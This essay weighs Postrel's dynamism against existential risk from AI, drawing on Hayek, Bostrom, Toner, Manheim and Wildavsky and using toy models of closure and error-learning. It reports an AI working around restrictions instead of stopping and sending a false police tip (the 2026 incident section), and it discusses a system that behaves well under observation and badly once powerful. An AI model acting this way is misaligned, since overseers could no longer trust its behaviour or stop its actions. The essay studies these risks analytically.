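# AI catastrophe and lock-in as threats to an open-ended future

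## Dynamism, stasis and existential catastrophe

An open-ended future is one in which people can still try new ways of living, notice their mistakes and change course. Some who value such a future oppose regulating artificial intelligence (AI) because a regulator has to decide in advance what others may build. Others in the AI policy disputes of the 2020s shared this ideal but rejected that conclusion. They argued that human extinction, a tyranny made permanent by AI, or the permanent lock-in of one set of values would end experimentation more completely than any regulator could, so anyone who wants the future to stay open has reason to reduce those risks. The ideal comes from *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), by the American journalist Virginia Postrel, and the account of the risks comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

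### Postrel's distinction

Postrel thought that the division between left and right no longer explained American politics. She opens with a 1995 episode of the CNN debate show *Crossfire*, whose producers had seated the antitechnology activist Jeremy Rifkin on the left and the conservative Pat Buchanan on the right. The two men found that they both dreaded the new high-tech economy and wanted government to bring back an older world of work. She thought they shared an anguish over a future that nobody could control or predict.

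Postrel named the two attitudes to such a future stasis and dynamism. She defines dynamism as "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation", so a country could change quickly under a government plan without being dynamic in her sense. Some people favor stasis because they want stability, and she calls them reactionaries. Others, whom she calls technocrats, want control. Technocrats may welcome the future, provided somebody is in charge of how it turns out. In her short summary of the book, Postrel writes that the society both groups want "changes only with permission from some central authority".

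Dynamists, by contrast, need not agree on what the future should look like, because they value the process. They still accept rules, and Postrel wants a few general principles that rarely change, within which people can set up narrower rules and let them compete. She remarks that Disneyland's rules may suit Disneyland without being right for everyone else.

### Why experiment might beat planning

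Much of the case for leaving the future open rests on a claim about knowledge that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that running an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but no mind does. He granted that a well-chosen board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows what has just come up for sale. Official statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. A central planner who works from statistics can't take them into account, so Hayek would leave the decision to the "man on the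 spot".

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose somebody finds a new use for it, or one source of supply disappears. The price of tin rises, so its users economise and some of them switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become scarcer, which leads to further adjustments in the goods made from them. Tens of thousands of people move in roughly the right direction, though hardly any of them know what happened and no one has given an order. Hayek didn't claim that the result is perfect. He thought the dispute was over whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should each plan for themselves, not over whether to plan at all.

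Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies*, a 2024 essay on Postrel's book, describes how she extends this reasoning from markets to invention. She argues that no single authority knows enough to foresee which new things will work, so many people have to be free to try. This adds to the original argument because the tin users are responding to a fact that somebody already knows, while an inventor is often looking for one that nobody can learn without building the thing and seeing what happens.

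The Autopia ride at Disneyland shows this on a small scale. Postrel recounts that Walt Disney imagined it as a pleasant way for children to learn the rules of the road. The children treated it as a demolition derby and smashed thirty of the original thirty-six cars. The park then rebuilt the ride so that the miniature cars stayed in their lanes. Nobody had planned the better version, and the designers learned what it needed from the failure of the first. It helped that the mistake destroyed only some small cars, leaving the park intact and its managers free to change their minds. Postrel distinguishes the two outlooks partly by whether we regard mistakes as "permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation".

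### What dynamists hold against central control

Postrel also objects that a central rule binds everyone, including people it doesn't fit. Her example is the compulsory air bag, which turned out to injure children and small adults. Owners who wanted theirs disconnected had to show a good reason, and a spokesman said regulators could not even consider a letter from someone who was merely scared. People who write such rules tend to assume that technology and tastes won't change. The rules also favour people with connections and the patience to sit through hearings over newcomers with odd ideas, who often lack both.

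Her more interesting worry is that machinery for managing change can serve people who want to stop it. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted most sales of silicone-gel breast implants. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, pointed out that the law demands positive proof of safety and denied making any judgment about values. Postrel replies that he had made one. The agency still allowed implants for reconstruction after a mastectomy, and a regulator can separate those patients from other women only by deciding whose reasons count. Campaigners who disliked the devices altogether had, on her account, got what they wanted from an agency that thought of itself as neutral. (She also held that no scientific evidence tied the implants to serious illness, and the example leans on that.)

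In a passage that DBx (2020) reprinted on the blog Cafe Hayek, Postrel lists stagnation, poverty and pain among dynamists' fears, and argues that seeking stability makes a society brittle and exposes it to "all sorts of disasters". So a dynamist can care a good deal about disaster. But the usual dynamist remedy is more freedom to adapt, which presupposes that people will survive the disaster and still be free.

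### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Bostrom set out to identify the dangers for which that presupposition fails. He sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster would affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. Probability can be added as a third dimension. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable disaster can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal disaster either kills them or irreversibly cripples them, so that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. A life sentence in prison is therefore terminal for the prisoner, even though it isn't fatal. Scope and intensity form a grid of six cells, and Bostrom filled five of them with familiar examples.

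| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically" reduce its potential. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Whether something is an existential risk depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then.

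The second half of the definition, in which people survive, concerns whether humanity can recover, not how much people suffer. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible, and terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups, but endurable for humanity as a whole because humanity could eventually recover. He then imagines a world government, perhaps created by a religious or ecological movement, that cannot be overthrown because it has advanced surveillance or mind control. This counts as existential because such a government could hold humanity down permanently.

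Bostrom's model for such a government is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which most of the citizens are content. The example implies, though he doesn't fully draw this out, that an everlasting regime of comfortable people counts as an existential catastrophe and a decade of mass murder does not, because it is not permanent. This would be grotesque as a moral ranking, but Bostrom doesn't offer it as one, and he notes that calling a disaster endurable does not mean calling it acceptable. Permanence is also his reason for thinking that we cannot approach such risks by trial and error.

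Bostrom's list included AI from the start. In one scenario, people build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than humans, and give it a badly chosen goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to set up a world government that reflects the group's peculiar values.

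The word "potential" implies some idea of what humanity should become. Bostrom had in mind a greater, "posthuman" civilisation with longer lives and larger minds, and he conceded that some of his scenarios count as disasters only given a view of what is desirable. Postrel declines to name a desirable end state and would measure the loss by the experiments that people could no longer make. A permanent world tyranny is a catastrophe by either measure, but the two can give different results in other cases. Bostrom might be much more disappointed than Postrel by a world that never became posthuman yet went on inventing and correcting itself.

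### AGI, lock-in and absorbing states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a common, looser definition: a system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of likely outcomes for some important feature of the long-run future. For example, many forms of government might be possible in the distant future until a lock-in leaves only one at all likely.

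In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a system never leaves once it enters. Extinction is the clearest example. A regime can last a long time without being an absorbing state. If it had a one per cent chance of falling each year, it could easily outlive everyone born under it, but it would have less than one chance in a hundred of lasting five centuries.

### How the two ideas met in AI policy

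In 2023 the dangers on Bostrom's list became a matter for legislation, and some of the proposals were of the kind Postrel had attacked. For some months, the part of the AI policy community most concerned with existential risk recommended that governments license the training of frontier models, the most capable of their day. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls two workshops she helped organise in August 2023 to work out how licensing might operate. The organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

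The other side replied in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) described it as a defence of infinite growth and a tirade against "collectivism, institutions, and risk management". The manifesto listed "existential risk" among the names used by what Andreessen described as a sixty-year campaign against technology and life. Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) noted that Hayek was one of the manifesto's patron saints. It compared Andreessen's creed with an older one among engineers, which had glorified the state, and argued that both used a grand vision to dismiss the mess and disagreement of the present. Postrel had made a similar criticism of technocrats, so praising markets and technology isn't enough to share her position.

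In these exchanges Bostrom's category mostly served as a reason for control and Hayek's argument as a reason against it. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, brought the two together in May 2025. She had read Postrel's book on the recommendation of Adam Thierer, a libertarian who works on AI policy, and thought it helped explain the "AI safety wars" of 2023 and 2024. Critics had called AI safety advocates anti-technology or averse to all risk, but the advocates she knew were early adopters who liked long-odds bets with huge rewards. She thought the critics were actually bothered by a preference for control in some of the proposals. Her examples were licensing and the long-unquestioned assumption that fewer leading AI projects, ideally only one, would be safer.

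Toner thought the dangers of AI remained despite faults in the proposed remedies. She recast those dangers, including AI takeover and people using AI to seize and keep power, as threats to a dynamic future. She did not conclude that AI safety is stasist by nature, and she pointed to growing worry within the field about concentrated power.

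## The argument that catastrophe ends openness more completely than regulation

Besides licensing and the preference for fewer AI projects, Toner considered it stasist to prevent misuse by keeping powerful models in few hands. She objected on the same grounds to the habit in some AI safety circles of asking people for their "theory of victory". Nearly all the theories she had heard involved a single project building AGI, and they usually left what happened next for later.

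People who wanted few AI projects argued that the leading ones could coordinate more easily if they got close to AGI without knowing how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem). They also argued that a government would have fewer organisations to watch. But both advantages come from having fewer independent decision-makers, which a dynamist sees as a drawback.

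Toner expected the field to reply that dynamism is no help to people who are dead or powerless. She agreed that catastrophic misuse and misaligned AI could be "game over for dynamism". She counts human agency as part of dynamism, so an active economy run by machines wouldn't qualify. But she thinks avoiding those outcomes is only a first step. If the world avoids them by massively concentrating power, it hasn't succeeded, because people would still have to find some arrangement that allows decentralised experiment. She guesses that such an arrangement will differ from today's as much as today's differs from feudalism.

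The essay appears in Toner's newsletter, *Rising Tide*, as "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI". Toner admits that she doesn't really have solutions, but she compares some existing policy ideas with five features that Postrel looks for in rules. Good rules let people act on their own knowledge, cover simple units that people can combine in many ways, allow credible, lasting and enforceable commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for rival sets of narrower rules inside them. Toner thinks transparency and whistleblower protections fit well, since they give outsiders something to act on and criticise. Independent audits help make commitments credible. Releasing models openly lets many people test and adapt them, though she wants some friction before anyone releases a frontier model this way. She also favours building technologies that defend against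 other technologies, but says she can't easily match that idea to any of the five features.

Toner doesn't estimate how likely any of the catastrophes is or how much experimentation a given rule would prevent. Without some comparison of the two, a critic could accept everything she writes about the dangers and still oppose every proposed rule.

### Manheim's reply

Manheim replied a week later in his newsletter, *Exploring Cooperation*, with "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism". He thought Toner had identified a key distinction, but that talk of dynamism tends to conflate two kinds of progress. One is building more of what people already know how to build, such as housing and power stations. The other is advancing technologies that change the terms on which everyone deals with everyone else.

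Manheim's argument comes from game theory. People learn to cooperate when they play a game repeatedly under rules that stay stable long enough for cooperation to benefit them. If a technology changes the payoffs faster than the players can work them out, cooperation tends not to emerge, or soon fails. Lasting commitments of the kind Postrel describes then become harder to make, and her rival sets of rules may not have time to develop. So very fast change could damage dynamism well before any catastrophe. Manheim adds that freedom for AI companies can conflict with dynamism in the rest of society, which is easy to miss if one asks only whether a policy is for or against change.

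He pictures possible technologies as a landscape that a society moves through. Most inventions barely change the society's path, some open up several very different paths, and a few places in the landscape are fixed points where dynamism ends. His examples of fixed points are extinction and perpetual dictatorship, so the term means the same as "absorbing state".

The point about speed seems right, but Manheim doesn't say how fast is too fast. Society coped with one of his own examples of an unforeseen effect, the car's influence on courtship in the 1950s. His remedy also raises Postrel's question of who is in charge again. He would rather rely on norms than on planners, yet he wants people to make an active collective choice about whether to build smarter-than-human AI, and somebody has to decide what counts as making that choice.

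### The argument in six premises

Neither essay sets the argument out step by step. It needs six premises:

1. Open-ended trial and error is worth preserving.
2. It requires people who are able to try things, and errors that they can correct.
3. Extinction, stable totalitarianism and value lock-in are absorbing states.
4. Regulation slows or narrows experiment, but people can undo it.
5. AI makes the absorbing states likely enough to matter.
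6. Some measures lower that likelihood without creating an absorbing state themselves.

Stable totalitarianism is a regime of total control that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing can dislodge it. Value lock-in means that all powerful actors hold values they are unlikely to change. The conclusion is that anyone who wants an open-ended future has a reason to support the kind of measures described in premise 6, even if they prevent some experiments.

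Only the claim that trial and error is worth preserving is purely a value judgment. Dynamists already hold it, so they can accept the argument without sharing Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman civilisation. The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is a matter of fact, but whether it is "enough to matter" depends on what somebody would give up to avoid it. The remaining four premises are factual, though of very different kinds. The premise that trial and error needs people who can try things is almost true by definition. Historical evidence can partly settle whether people manage to repeal regulations. Whether a regime could last for ever depends on future technology and politics, and nobody can test it in advance.

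A dynamist who doubts the argument will probably focus on whether any measures lower the risk without closing off any options. One candidate is the halt that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would stop dangerous advances in AI capability until development can proceed without risks such as extinction and misuse, while people keep access to current, safe applications. The halt is nominally temporary, but it would never end if nobody could show that the risks had gone, so much depends on who judges that and by what test. Toner's audits and whistleblower protections don't raise this worry, though they may also do less to lower the risk.

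### A toy model of closure and slowdown

The premises establish only that there is some reason to accept a loss of experiments. They don't indicate how large a loss, and a toy model gives a rough idea. Suppose people carry out N experiments a year for as long as their society stays open, and each year brings the same small chance h that it closes for ever. The society then stays open for 1/h years on average, which is a thousand years if h is 0.1%. If regulation removes a share r of the experiments, the expected total is

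N(1 − r)/h

If the regulation also cuts h from 0.1% to 0.05%, the open society can expect to last 2,000 years instead of 1,000. The expected total number of experiments then stays the same if the regulation removes half of each year's experiments, and rises if it removes fewer than half.

Half is a startlingly high price, and nearly all of the return on it arrives in the distant future. Over the next 100 years alone, the same cut raises the expected number of open years only from about 95.2 to 97.5, and so pays for losing only about 2.4% of experiments. (If the risk is spread evenly through each year, the expected number of open years within T years is (1 − e^(−hT))/h.) Here is how the result changes with the number of years that somebody counts:

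| Years counted | Expected open years, h = 0.1% | Expected open years, h = 0.05% | Loss of experiments that the cut pays for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95.2 | 97.5 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 787 | 19.7% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,987 | 49.7% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |

Discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. If an experiment counts 3% less for each year before it happens, the cut in risk offsets the loss of about 1.6% of experiments, even with no limit on the years counted.

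Two people can accept all six premises and still disagree about almost any particular rule, because one considers the next ten thousand years and the other considers the next hundred. The argument yields a trade-off, so a dynamist can't reject a rule merely because it reduces experiment. Anyone who proposes a rule must do more than point out that extinction is permanent, and give some idea of how far the rule would lower the risk and what its downsides would be.

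### Does a higher risk strengthen the case?

With no limit on the years counted, the argument does not get stronger as the danger grows. Halving h makes up for losing half of all experiments whether h starts at 0.1% or at 10%. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk, reaches the same result with a model in which every century has the same value and carries the same risk. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction is then worth that fraction of one century, so halving it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, halving it prevents more catastrophes, but each one prevented saves a shorter future because another is likely to follow soon.

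If a measure cuts the yearly risk by a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction, a higher starting risk weakens the case for it. Cutting a risk of 0.1% by 0.05 percentage points justifies losing half of all experiments, but the same cut to a risk of 1% justifies losing only 5%. Over a short horizon, a higher starting risk strengthens the case, as one would expect. For someone who counts only the next 100 years, halving a yearly risk of 1% justifies losing about 20% of experiments, compared with 2.4% when the risk is 0.1%.

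The case is far stronger if today's danger is temporary. *High risk, low reward* also models a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then drops for good. If risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, then by the paper's formula, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about sixteen centuries. In the toy model, that would justify giving up every experiment this century, provided that people could start again afterwards and that the pause didn't prolong the danger. If the perils last fifty centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century. So a dynamist who is asked for a large, supposedly temporary sacrifice ought to ask what will end the danger. The paper finds the usual answers, such as growing wisdom, too weak to justify assuming a drop of that size. It sets aside the suggestion that AI could end the perils by putting civilisation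 under a single entity able to manage every risk. A dynamist couldn't welcome that solution anyway, since it might well be one of the closures that the argument was meant to prevent.

### Whose future counts

The toy model counts every future experiment, whoever carries it out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, and gets very different results. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with the medicine a successful one would bring. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

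This calculation takes one moral standpoint, and Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations to other work. But it shows that regulation could deprive people of more than new gadgets. If AI would cure ageing, a rule that delayed it would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Even so, launching at the first opportunity is generally not the best option in his more detailed models. The best option is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because he assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study.

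Discounting future years weakens the case for caution in the toy model, but in Bostrom's simplest timing model it favours a later launch, because the very long lives that justify the gamble lie mostly in the future. If life after AGI would also be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch instead. Somebody who cares little about later years therefore won't necessarily favour speed.

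### Where the model breaks down

The 50% figure assumes that closure is permanent. Suppose instead that each closed regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, so that it lasts a century on average, and that people can then experiment again. With h at 0.1%, society would be open about 91% of the time in the long run. Halving h would raise that to about 95%, which would offset the loss of only about 4.5% of experiments. A century of tyranny would be horrible, but it gives dynamists a reason to accept regulation only about a tenth as strong as permanent tyranny does.

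Experiments also differ in value, so a simple count could overstate or understate the loss. Losing half of them may do little harm if a regulator is removing the hundredth version of a familiar product. But if hearings and paperwork mostly deter newcomers with odd ideas, even a 2% loss may do great harm. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve that shows its value at each moment. Something like that curve ought to replace the count, though dynamists would find it hard to draw, since they hold that nobody knows beforehand which experiments will turn out best.

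How quickly extra benefits lose their value also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which AI-driven growth raises the risk of extinction towards a ceiling. If the benefit of extra consumption falls steeply enough, a planner will tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. With a slower decline, the planner will tolerate much more risk, and more still if growth is faster. Experiments are presumably similar, in that people who already have plenty of them lose less by giving some up.

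The model also ties the risk to the number of years that pass, but it may depend instead on the number of experiments people run. If each experiment had the same small chance of closing the future, the expected number before closure would be one divided by that chance, however quickly people ran them. Slowing all experiments equally would then delay closure without changing the expected total, so regulation would help only if it singled out the dangerous ones. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes a closely related point about speeding progress up. If humanity's end has a fixed date, reaching every advance a year early adds a year at the highest level of progress. If some invention causes the end, reaching every advance a year early also brings the end a year early, and people lose a year. The essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps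 getting better.

Regulation can raise h as well as lower it, which makes the formula harder to use. If a licensing regime cuts the yearly chance of an AI takeover by 0.05 percentage points but raises the yearly chance of a permanent tyranny by the same amount, people have given up their experiments for nothing. Toner's objection to concentrating power amounts to a warning about this case.

Slowing technology down can raise the risk even without any concentration of power. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly danger depends on how advanced technology is. A society that stops developing faces the same danger every year, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Going backwards would not avoid the risk either. If a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, the danger might be much lower for a time, but people would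 then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If further development does eventually lead to safety, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous stage on the way.

Their result isn't an argument against all regulation. In their fuller model, a planner can reduce the danger by sacrificing some consumption, for example by banning a risky production process. Richer societies are willing to sacrifice more, so the danger can rise at first and then fall as technology advances. The result also concerns speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the pace of all research.

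Their conclusion is less clear for dangers that come from developing something new than for dangers that come from living with it afterwards. Stopping development can avoid the first kind of danger entirely, but postponing a risky step may leave its danger unchanged. Much of the concern about superintelligence is about the danger of developing it, which suggests that a delay helps mainly if people use it to make that step safer. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. If growth is already below that rate, a rule that slows all technology further means fewer experiments and a higher chance of catastrophe.

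## Trial and error when one error can end the trials

If trial and error is the best way to find out what works, it may also be the best way to find out what is safe. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change can be dangerous. He understood trial and error as accepting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones. He contrasted it with "trial without error", a rule he attributed to the economist David Pearce, under which nobody may introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it will create. Wildavsky objected that people often can't know how a new thing will turn out before they try it, so the rule, taken literally, forbids every trial. A looser version that only makes trials more expensive still reduces their number.

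Forgone trials do harm too, though the harm is harder to see. An old hazard goes on hurting people when nobody is allowed to test the product that would have removed it. If a regulator bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may switch to one they know much less about. People who no longer face a familiar danger can also forget how to cope with it. Wildavsky therefore usually preferred what he called resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape.

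Wildavsky called the opposite strategy anticipation. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind", which resembles Hayek's objection to central planning. Opponents of AI regulation have used his argument. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI 2024) cited him against SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed and its governor vetoed, and complained that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the right safety measures.

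Wildavsky agreed, however, that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined in *The Prophylactic Presidency* conditions in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, so people would have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But the passage is about a society that has lost confidence in its institutions or sees its surroundings as precarious, and Wildavsky distrusted such perceptions. In *Trial Without Error*, written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted him. He thought real dangers were unlikely to have grown so quickly in so many parts of life at once, and looked for the cause of the new fearfulness "rather more in what is in us". His followers can therefore agree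 that some errors are unrecoverable and still doubt that AI will produce any.

### Errors that nobody can learn from

Bostrom thought that people's whole approach to risk came from disasters that had happened many times, such as earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. They saw what happened, limited the damage and learned from it. He considered this unworkable for existential risks. People would need to foresee new kinds of threat and act decisively before anything had gone wrong, and he accepted that this could have moral as well as economic costs. (World surveillance is one form that such foresight could take.)

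Adam Thierer, who had recommended Postrel's book to Toner, put Wildavsky's case to Jason Crawford, a writer on the history and philosophy of progress, in an online discussion. Thierer planned to extend the same framework to AI in his next book. Crawford largely agreed, with one reservation about catastrophic risks, where errors are unacceptable, and above all existential risks, where people can neither learn from an error nor recover from it. He added that the worse a risk is, the more analysis and planning it needs beforehand.

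Crawford's last remark makes this a matter of degree, which seems right. Drug companies do something similar when they try a compound on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands. Still, somebody has to decide which risks are bad enough to count as exceptions, and Wildavsky had seen how easily the list could grow. If the smallest chance of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, it is enough to halt any change. Crawford's exception will soon cover everything unless it requires some evidence that a particular technology could cause an unrecoverable error.

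Such evidence is hard to get. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" on his own list of ways humanity might die out. He also pointed out that people had predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway, so a correct prediction doesn't always prevent the outcome. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that if people today can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence, so the routes that only a superintelligence could find are missing from any list. And a convincing warning will probably lead people to avert the disaster, after which nobody can point to the disaster as proof.

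### When small failures warn of large ones

Nobody can learn from a fatal error, but people may learn from smaller, earlier ones. Bostrom conceded this for meteors, since small impacts help people estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy the species. He thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

Experience on a small scale can also mislead. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer in 1945, who had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Leahy was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said so "as an expert in explosives". But ordinary explosives work by chemical reactions, and no amount of experience with them would reveal a nuclear chain reaction.

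A case of accidental virus engineering is closer to a useful warning. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse they infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident directly harmed only laboratory mice, and it alerted people that a similar change might make human smallpox deadlier. But the researchers soon published their work openly, so the warning was also available to anyone who might want such a virus.

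A small failure protects people only if it resembles the fatal one closely enough to teach them something, somebody notices it in time, and somebody then fixes the cause. How much this matters is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a share q of all errors is fatal, and that people learn from a share a of the rest and remove the danger. Errors continue until one of these two things happens. The chance that the fatal error comes first is

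q / (q + (1 − q)a)

If resemblance, notice and repair each have an even chance, a is only 12.5%. Here is the chance of a fatal error for different values:

| Share of errors that are fatal | Each step succeeds half the time | Each step succeeds nine times in ten | Each step always succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7.5% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 13% | 10% |

Better learning makes a large difference, as Wildavsky would expect. When one error in a hundred is fatal, it can cut the danger to less than a fifth. But even perfect learning can't reduce the danger below q, the chance that a given error is fatal, because the first error may be the fatal one. That part of Bostrom's objection still holds. The calculation also assumes that q is constant, but with AI it would probably rise as the systems became more capable, so a long run of harmless errors by weak systems would be less reassuring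 than it looks.

### Resilience and gradual trust

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to get plenty of chances to learn. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity, whose effects will spread over decades. On their account, organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone considers giving it important decisions.

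Testing alone doesn't always catch errors. A tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients seemed accurate when its developer checked it, then missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A licensing committee probably wouldn't have spotted this from the accuracy figures. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how much developers could expand testing from one round to the next.

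Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prepare for harm without trying to predict exactly what form it will take. They favour early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and defences outside the AI model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email whether a person or an AI wrote it. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few developers, because a flaw in one model would then affect everyone who relied on it. Their programme is about as good as any dynamist approach to AI safety so far, and much of it would help under almost any view of the risks.

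But the programme still depends on prediction. It works best if dangerous failures come after many milder ones of the same kind, and expecting AI to fail in that order is a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they can't be certain of their forecasts, and that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

The forecast is least reliable for a system that behaves well while it is weak or under observation and badly once it has power. Such a system would pass all the lesser tests, as a safe one would, so we couldn't distinguish them by extending trust gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, since developers can look for it in a model's internal workings and use other AI to help detect it. A dynamist who relies on gradual trust has to hope they are right and that detection methods improve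 at least as fast as the ability to deceive.

### A small failure in 2026

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done on outside organisations' websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Anthropic found that they had minimal real-world impact and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

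They partly resemble the failures that people fear. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most were cases of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A far more capable system with that habit might work around an attempt to switch it off, but getting past an obstacle in an errand is still far from seeking power.

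*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that one action in July went undetected until late September, a delay the affected organisation called unacceptable. Its spam filter had stopped the message, so nobody there had any reason to investigate, and it learned of the incident only when Anthropic got in touch. The filter was the sort of outside defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it worked. But a defence that stops an error from doing harm can also hide it, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting.

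Once Anthropic knew, it turned off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and began changing how it trains its models. After the earlier incidents, it had temporarily halted some training and some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, and a competitor in more of a hurry might not. The July action did little harm in the ten weeks before anyone found it, but ten weeks would be far too long with a system that could do serious damage in a day.

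Cutting off an AI's internet access can also keep errors small without giving up trials. Bostrom suggested similar precautions for tiny self-replicating machines, which engineers could keep in sealed containers or make dependent on a chemical that doesn't exist in the wild. He feared that people might not take such precautions, especially in an arms race.

### Static societies and the atomic bomb

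The physicist David Deutsch offers a more ambitious reply in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that a static society preserves its way of life by suppressing its members' creativity, and eventually perishes when it meets a problem it lacks the knowledge to solve. If he is right, a general halt to discovery would eventually be fatal too. Since nobody can take precautions against unforeseen dangers, he thinks a society's best protection is its ability to create knowledge quickly.

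The mathematician John von Neumann had reached a similar view of safety in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He thought that most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong, and that the only safety lay in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgement". He also saw that people had once absorbed faster technological progress by spreading its effects over a larger area, but that those effects now covered the whole earth. When a static society died out in the past, people elsewhere survived and could do better, but a civilisation that covers the planet has no neighbours to learn from its mistakes. Deutsch's argument gives people a strong reason to keep creating knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular experiment is safe.

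People can sometimes create knowledge without a physical failure. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and criticise them, so that they can reject a bad idea before it harms anyone. For example, physicists on the US atomic bomb project wondered whether the heat of an explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. They couldn't safely find out by experiment, so they calculated whether the reaction could release heat faster than the hot air would lose it through radiation. They concluded that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

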